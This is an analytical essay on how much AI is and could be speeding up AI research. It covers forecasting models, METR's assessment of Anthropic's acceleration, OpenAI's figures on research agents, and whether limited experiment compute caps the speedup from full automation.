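A superhuman coder that left taste unchanged would therefore speed up progress about fourfold. The superhuman AI researcher would also improve taste. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best a taste of 3.7, which puts the company's average at about 1.1. Replacing everyone with AI systems as good as the best researcher multiplies taste by 3.4 and brings the overall speedup to about 15x. The superintelligent AI researcher, two more median-to-best gaps above that, would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, for a speedup of about 200x. The model also limits how good taste can become, which would lower the 200x figure.

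These multipliers are hand calculations at middle settings, not results from the project's simulations. The superhuman AI researcher's multiplier depends on a ceiling, which is how much unlimited coding labour could speed up experimentation on the same chips. The multiplier would be about 5x with a ceiling of 2x and about 36x with a ceiling of 201x, and it passes 20x only if the ceiling is above about 42x. The gap between the best and median researchers matters too, but the forecasters have changed their estimate of it little. In mid-2026 Lifland raised it from 3.7 to 4, which moves the multiplier from 15x to 16x.

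The reader who summarised the model doubted that its equations hold so far from present conditions. The model's settings come from estimates of what human researchers would do with far more labour or computing power. Superhuman researchers might learn to run each experiment with less, which would raise the multiplier. But the reader had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times better.

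### Why the forecasters expected less help before full automation

With Lifland's median settings, the new model moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone.

Part of the change corrected a mistake. The old model implicitly assumed that improvements never get harder to find, so a lasting 2x boost to research permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It also overestimated the speedup from partly capable AI systems. A system halfway to the superhuman coder got half of the coder's speedup on a logarithmic scale, or a little over 2x. About half of this excess came from a bug, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of curve. Including experiment compute, which the old model had left out, added another year to the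 delay.

These corrections mostly affect the forecast date of full automation rather than the multiplier that follows it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also criticises the date. A single setting, which controls whether each step up to longer tasks is easier for AI systems than the last, could shift the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

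### Which disagreements are real?

The table compares the estimates for AI systems that can do the whole job. The 15x is the hand calculation from the model's formula.

| Source | Date | Method | Assumed workforce | AI R&D multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | March 2024 | Interviews with five researchers | 30 copies of each employee at 30x speed | 2–39x, median about 6x (converted) |
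| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Polls, surveys and guesses | 30 times the staff at 30x speed, all as good as the best | 25x |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Comparison of three imaginary companies | 50 times the staff at 50x speed, all among the world's best | Around 20x |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Formula with estimated settings | Same as AI 2027 | About 15x (5–36x, depending on the ceiling) |

The interviewees' average of 5x and AI 2027's 25x reflect nearly the same belief. Kokotajlo and Lifland got from 5x to 25x by leaving out growth in computing power, which doubled the figure, and by assuming better researchers, which multiplied it by 2.5.

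METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about rapid acceleration from automated AI research, defined as a more than threefold increase in the rate of AI progress. If half of progress comes from algorithms, an AI R&D multiplier of 5 is enough to reach that threshold. Someone could therefore be confident of rapid acceleration and still think a multiplier of 20 very unlikely.

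The period a question covers also affects the answer. AI 2027 deliberately excludes the growing difficulty of finding improvements from its multiplier, but an interviewee asked about ten years of progress would have to account for it. Researcher 4's estimates of 10x and 3x may therefore be consistent with each other.

The estimates still differ when the definitions are the same. Researchers 1 and 3 considered the same workforce and growth in computing power, yet their answers for overall progress differ more than tenfold. They disagree about how much a company could learn from a fixed supply of chips. The ceiling in the AI Futures Model quantifies the same uncertainty, and so does the adjustment Kokotajlo and Lifland made to their poll. If they had kept the poll's 60% instead of lowering it to 40%, their 26x estimate would have been about 52x.

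### How far to trust the numbers

The samples are tiny and far from random. Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The quality factor comes from eight friends of the forecasters. The interviews took place in March 2024, when none of the interviewees had worked with AI agents like today's.

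The estimates are also not independent. Lifland helped develop the three-company argument, AI 2027's forecast and the AI Futures Model, and gave feedback on the interviews. Davidson and Houlden assume the same 30 copies at 30 times human speed, and Davidson also worked on the interviews. The agreement of several estimates on 15x to 25x mostly reflects what a small group of people who read each other's work finds plausible. The wide spread among the interviewees is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

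These forecasts also can't be compared with an actual outcome. The closest thing to one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a company that still relies on human researchers. The assessment has already changed the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that if METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They had not expected this, and all of them now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of that somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

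Within a year, the same forecasters first lowered their expectations for partly automated research and then found that it was moving faster than in their original scenario. That is a reason to distrust their precise figures, but not evidence that their multiplier for full automation is too low. A larger speedup from coding tools could mean that chips matter less than they assumed, or just that the tools improved sooner. Companies could get better evidence on how much chips matter than a poll of six people provides by cutting a few teams' computing power by 90% now and measuring how much their research slows.

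## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The best measurement so far comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to study its research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. In results published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because its researchers now use AI. Anthropic's staff believe AI makes them many times more productive, while figures from OpenAI suggest a much smaller speedup than METR's.

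### Two years of progress in one

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past data on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and records of how much code people wrote and how much they spent on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi quotes the full list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

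The main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's gains would have taken about two years.

This figure depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic's estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7x. METR's is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi notes that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise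 never changed.

Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff who worked on the project also think the pace has about doubled, but they disagreed among themselves and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. If the models have improved less at messier work, the real speedup is smaller. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

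### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that growth in training compute didn't cause the faster pace. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace only if that growth had sped up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but considers that number very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

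One such cause is a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that on three of four measures, models that reason at length before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models. This speedup came with heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), when AI systems helped researchers far less than they do now. More recently, *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as half a year's normal progress in two months, but Anthropic credited the jump to human research.

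Spending could also explain part of the speedup. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. Ruling out training compute doesn't answer these points. A company can speed up its research without any help from AI by hiring more people or buying more chips for experiments. METR saw data on headcount, so it may have good reasons for its 80%, but the public can't check them.

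Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

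Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to look fast. But METR takes no payment for its work, and its findings differed from what the company had been telling the public. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read a private version of the August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

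METR also looked for anything that might hold back progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident about this because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Converting the result into an AI R&D multiplier

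METR's 1.9x is an overall progress multiplier, because the index reflects growth in compute as well as better methods. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, the corresponding AI R&D multiplier is

(1.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2.8

This assumes AI caused the whole speedup. If AI caused only 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised overall progress to 1.72 times the old pace, and the AI R&D multiplier is about 2.4. The table shows the same calculation for the ends of METR's subjective range.

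| Overall speedup | AI R&D multiplier if AI caused all of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.9x | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 3x | 5.0 | 4.2 |

These figures assume that every point on the index requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. They also depend on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that share at perhaps 60% or 80%, and a share of 70% would lower the 2.4 to 2.0. The multiplier would be slightly higher if measured against researchers with no AI at all, since Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI before October 2025.

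### Why do staff feel twelve times as productive?

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the estimate for Mythos 5 was half that. Even a twelvefold gain in productivity is consistent with progress only doubling. By Davidson and Houlden's square-root rule, making every researcher 12 times as productive would make algorithmic progress only 3.5 times as fast. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would then be about 2.2 times as fast.

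So METR's result doesn't show that the staff are wrong. METR still treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed the case in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and objected to the sample size and to the questions' granularity and framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

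The best-known example of people misjudging how much AI helps them is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been about 20% faster. Newer tools do speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and so many developers refuse to work without them that METR can no longer run the same kind of trial. But people can presumably still misjudge the size of the speedup.

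In an earlier Anthropic survey, in March 2026, the median answer was a 4x productivity gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely.

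By the square-root rule, an AI R&D multiplier of 2.4 requires an average uplift of about 6x across all of Anthropic's research. That is half of what the polls suggest, but well above what the company's output of code implies.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents began writing most of it. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's total output.

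Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI hasn't helped with the other half. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of their time:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

In this model, researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work. The uplift barely changes, from 2.75x at an elasticity of 0.5 to 3.07x at an elasticity of 3. At 0.5, code is a poor substitute, so researchers use the time they save for other things. To produce eight times the code in a sixth of their time, they must be writing it about 23 times faster. At 3, they code almost all day and are only about four times faster at it.

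If code couldn't replace any other work, researchers would have no use for more of it until they had done the thinking and testing that go with it. The amount of code they produced could then never more than double, however fast the tools became. An eightfold increase therefore means that code can replace some other work, unless much of the code is padding or of little use.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code probably overstates the increase in useful code. Kwa considers a case in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x. AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold increase and lowers the uplift to about 2x. Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5x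 from coding agents alone. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks this relies too heavily on one measure and suggests that the real increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only 1.6x in the simple formula.

Kwa converts a 2.8x uplift into an AI R&D multiplier of 1.77, using a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of labour and the 0.45 power of compute. Overall progress would then be about 1.4 times faster, which is near the bottom of METR's range. Kwa's estimate may be low partly because it is for the spring, before Anthropic had its newest models, and excludes help with work other than coding. But METR's 1.9x is an average since October 2025, and in the last quarter of that year Anthropic's engineers were merging only 2.5 times as much code as before. Either AI helps a lot with the rest of research, or causes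 other than AI explain more of Anthropic's speedup than METR's 80% guess implies. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

### What OpenAI's figures add

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

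These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
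| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited humans with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

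Between May and October, the agents' daily running time per researcher rose 11-fold, from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would cost $2,400. These figures don't measure how much faster the research goes, since agents can spend a lot of time on work of little value.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. These answers are more useful than guesses about their own productivity, because we can convert them into a change in pace. By Greenblatt's formula, a team with 30% less compute would work at about 85% of its old pace, so agents that make up for that loss speed up research by about 1.2x. Applying Davidson and Houlden's figures for adding people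 to a 40% loss of staff gives almost the same result. Some respondents may have compared frontier agents with weaker ones instead of with none, in which case the full benefit of AI is larger.

OpenAI's model scores suggest a similarly modest speedup. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, scores have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, although the two periods overlap and the comparison is rough. Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than OpenAI is, or it may have started from a slower pace.

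### Do benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do?

Naam thinks benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI systems do real work. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the longest task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% reliability in early 2026. Naam compares newer estimates, extrapolated from capabilities indices, with the success rates that OpenAI and Google report for real work. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's agents complete real tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's complete tasks of about nine minutes. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

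METR had expected some gap because its benchmark times come from skilled programmers who are new to a problem, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the actual gap is much bigger and still growing. The figure for OpenAI already allows for vague or impossible requests.

Some of METR's results support Naam. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed a standard benchmark's tests. METR also had six models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. Human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* describes an Anthropic test in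 which Mythos Preview made a piece of training code run 52 times faster. That code was very inefficient to begin with, whereas the speedrun's contributors had already removed most of the inefficiency from theirs.

The best reply to Naam is that AI can speed up research without being 80% reliable. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, roughly ten times longer than Naam's 16 minutes. Most OpenAI researchers run at least four agents at once at peak times, so they can discard the failures. This is worthwhile only if failures are easy to spot, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that seemingly finished work sometimes contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Still, METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and an assistant with a short time horizon can be very useful.

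The gap may also be growing partly because researchers give improved agents harder tasks of the same nominal length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate affect its success rates, but these changes could have inflated the rates instead.

Naam's comparison therefore matters more for when full automation will arrive than for how fast research is going today. It would weaken METR's 1.9x only if benchmarks had become more misleading since October 2025. If they had always exaggerated progress by the same proportion, both the old and new rates would be too high, but their ratio would be the same.

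### What a doubling today implies about 20x

If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would be only ten times as productive. Automating the last tenth would remove that limit, so the speedup could rise sharply at the end. A 2.4x speedup under partial automation is therefore compatible with a 20x speedup under full automation.

METR's result would be more informative if we knew the true uplift, because we could then work out how strongly the pace of research responds to labour. Under the square-root rule, a 20x speedup requires 400 times as much research labour. If Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive and the AI R&D multiplier is only 2.4, the response is weaker than the rule assumes, and that much labour would give only about 9x. With the same multiplier, it would give about 20x if the true uplift is 6x, and more than 40x if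 it is 4x. The available estimates of uplift run from below 2x to 12x, so we can't yet use METR's result to predict whether the speedup would be above or below 20x. Anthropic could narrow the range by having some teams work without AI for a few weeks and measuring how much less they get done.

Even a precise figure for uplift would not show where bottlenecks will appear or whether each gain will lead to the next. A company whose research runs two or three times faster may still be far from a limit that would stop it at five or ten times, so the lack of bottlenecks at Anthropic is weak evidence about a company with hundreds of times the labour and the same chips. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from one gain to the next would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself.

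## Would limited computing power for experiments keep the multiplier below 20x?

Full automation would give an AI company hundreds of times as much research labour, but no extra chips. AI research is largely empirical, and finding out whether a new training method works means training a model with it. The earlier estimate that a company like AutomatedCorp would go 13 to 20 times faster depends on the pace rising with the square root of labour, however much labour there is. The pace won't keep rising at that rate if researchers run short of experiments to learn from.

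In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson presents the objection as an argument between a sceptic and an advocate. The advocate admits that researchers will eventually make the best possible use of their chips, but expects them to keep up a very fast pace from then on. The sceptic replies that the pace will fall because discoveries get harder, so each one will take more experiments than the last. That reply concerns the months after automation, whereas the initial multiplier depends on how far labour can replace chips.

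### How high labour alone can push the pace

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, already reduced to allow for crowding, and K is experiment compute. If we measure both relative to a company with only human researchers, that company has L = K = 1 and F = 1, so F is the AI R&D multiplier. The weight α sets how much labour matters relative to compute. (The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of formula, but attaches α to compute.) The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

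When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and with K fixed at 1 the formula reduces to

F = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2x, so an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could at most double the pace. The ceiling rises to 16x at σ = 0.8 and reaches 20x at about σ = 0.81. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^α × K^(1 − α), which is the square-root rule when the weights are equal.

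A real company would have a lot of labour, but not an unlimited amount. The last column of the table shows the speedup from 400 times as much labour, the amount needed for a 20x speedup under the square-root rule.

| σ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Speedup with 400 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 2.0x |
| 0.7 | 5x | 4.2x |
| 0.8 | 16x | 7.1x |
| 0.81 | 20x | 7.6x |
| 0.83 | 32x | 8.6x |
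| 0.91 | about 1,000x | 13x |
| 1 | none | 20x |

So even if the ceiling is above 20x, a company may not be able to reach 20x. At σ = 0.83, where the ceiling is 32x, it would need more than 100,000 times as much labour to do so. Unless σ is close to 1, the company would also have to learn more from the same chips.

### Estimates borrowed from factories

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research and gave an example from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval found in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US factories is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 5x. As Davidson understands it, estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings from about 2x to 100x.

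Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI. The studies usually compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold, while automation would change it by a factor of hundreds. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists use it mainly because its mathematics is convenient. This is an equally good reason to distrust a ceiling of 5x and the square-root rule, which comes from the same formula.

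Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that when labour suddenly becomes plentiful, companies can't use it well at first, but later invent ways of working that suit it. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. They could certainly rewrite their procedures that quickly, but they would need experiments to find out which procedures lead to better models, and those experiments would run no faster than before.

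The factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Factories also have fewer ways to get by with less equipment. Davidson points out that AI researchers can run smaller experiments, while a washing machine factory has no similar option.

Davidson's other main argument is that a low σ has implausible consequences. A ceiling below 10x would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't improve algorithms ten times faster on today's chips. Davidson doesn't believe this, and doubts any ceiling below 30x, which leaves σ between about 0.83 and 1. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, but three of the five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 gave answers that imply a multiplier of only 2x to 6x from 900 times the labour.

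Even if Davidson's range is right, 400 times the labour gives a multiplier of between 8.6x and 20x, so it reaches 20x only at the upper end. Davidson considers this difference small, because the post is mainly about whether progress could keep accelerating, and the gap becomes large only with far more labour. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

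### Four AI companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, the price of compute and the amount the companies used. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using much more compute per person:

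ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

For example, suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 2, compute per researcher should rise fourfold, and if σ is 0, it should stay the same.

When Whitfill and Wu measured compute directly, they got σ = 2.58, which means there is no ceiling on the speedup. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, and got σ = −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

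Both answers come from the same trend, the growth of spending on compute relative to wages. Chips were getting cheaper, so if researchers need chips, the companies were replacing people with chips. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. If researchers need those experiments, the companies were spending more on compute because they couldn't do without the experiments.

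We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data contain no evidence about what companies do when that number changes. They warn in a footnote that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

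Newer evidence contradicts the one-third figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The rest, about nine times as much, went on experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but it varies between companies, and nobody has published how it changed between 2014 and 2024.

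The high estimate of σ is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling on the speedup above 300x, but 400 times the labour would give only about 12x. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, taking training compute into account shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but it reversed the conclusion.

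The study has few observations, and chips, staff and training runs all grew together, so it shows only that the answer depends on which experiments researchers need. Later work hasn't reduced this uncertainty. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues described the evidence as mixed.

METR's later findings count against the lowest values of σ. They suggest an AI R&D multiplier of about 2.4 at Anthropic, but at σ = 0, AI help could not have sped up research at all. With equal weights, a multiplier of 2.4 requires σ above 0.56. This assumes Anthropic's experiment compute didn't start growing faster at the same time, which outsiders can't check.

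Companies could measure σ directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper, but doubling is probably too small a change. The gains from doubling each input separately multiply to 2 if σ is 1 and to 1.94 if σ is 0.8, a difference no manager could judge. With tenfold changes the results are 10 and 7.2, which a well-run experiment might distinguish.

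### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

If a better method makes training twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at any given level of capability. Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, because researchers need experiments, and the number they can run isn't fixed even if the number of chips is. But the same method also makes the largest training runs twice as effective. If researchers can learn only from near-frontier experiments, each experiment must now reach a higher level of capability, so the company can't run any more of them than before.

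Davidson replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Recent figures support his claim that training runs have outgrown the chip supply. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year, while an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has the world's AI chips growing 3.3x a year. But the leading companies may not have had to cut back on near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which roughly matches the growth of training runs. The number of researchers also rose, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

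In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt's main reply on compute is that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on compute and labour in 2012, that growth would have less than doubled the pace of research for the same number of researchers, so companies would have had little reason to keep buying chips for experiments. They kept buying them, which is good evidence against a low σ for raw compute. But the largest models also grew enormously, so the number of near-frontier experiments may have grown very little. If so, we can't infer from the history since AlexNet what would happen if researchers had many more of those experiments, or much more labour for each one.

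A lot therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Sometimes they can, as with the training rule Muon, which worked well on the small models of the NanoGPT speedrun before developers of far larger models adopted it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these methods. But they warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

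The transformer shows how both can be true. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run. A researcher who tested it at only one small size would have badly underestimated it. Testing at two small sizes would have shown the advantage growing, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for a large model. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer was worth studying.

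### Could AI researchers learn more from each chip?

Doubling both inputs in the production function doubles F, so the ceiling rises in proportion to K. If K stands for useful experiments rather than chips, researchers can raise the ceiling by designing experiments that need less computing power. At σ = 0.5, cutting the computing power needed per experiment to a tenth would raise the ceiling from 2x to 20x.

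To reach 20x, a company with 400 times the labour would need about 10 times as many useful experiments per chip if σ is 0.5, 5.6 times as many if it is 0.7, and 3.7 times as many if it is 0.8. In Forethought's interviews, Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain from smaller experiments alone, while Researcher 1 expected 5%. Some of these gains may already be counted in σ, which includes the savings from thinking harder in order to use fewer chips. Only savings beyond those already included in σ would raise the ceiling.

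Experiments will probably need much less computing power by the time companies automate their research. Greenblatt suggests that training a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 might then take 100 H100s about a week. A company with 10 million chips that used three-fifths of them for experiments could train 60,000 such models at once. Human researchers could run the same experiments, so this wouldn't automatically raise the multiplier. But they might have more computing power than they could use well, and extra labour helps more when labour is the scarce input. At σ = 0.8, if the number of possible experiments quadrupled while the human staff stayed the same size, the ceiling would rise from 16x to 34x. This helps only if researchers can learn something about the best models of the time from these smaller experiments.

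Davidson's highest-ranked reply is that a company needs only one good route to better AI. It might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software around its models, or use models to produce better training data, and it could put its labour into whichever route needs the fewest chips. But such routes may yield only limited gains. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already getting half of the possible performance out of its chips can only become twice as fast. They also consider a system whose cost is the sum of the costs of two processes. If AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the cost, and progress stalls.

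### How do AI companies divide their compute?

So far we have given labour and compute equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to check this. If a company minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its weight. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in total, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else. Even if all of that went to researchers, labour's share of research spending would be 41%, though it could be higher if the total excludes stock-based pay.

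The survey of OpenAI's research staff gives labour almost the same weight, about 0.41, if losing 30% of a team's compute is as bad as losing 40% of its people. At that weight, 400 times the labour would give only about 12x, even with σ = 1. But both estimates are too low to apply to L, because they reflect the value of extra people, who get in each other's way, and L already allows for crowding. Correcting for this with Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 raises the weight to 0.54 and the speedup to 25x. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable guess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of two-thirds, at which 20x would take 8,000 times the labour.

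Automated researchers also run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, but it must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100% now. Full automation would require many more chips to run these models.

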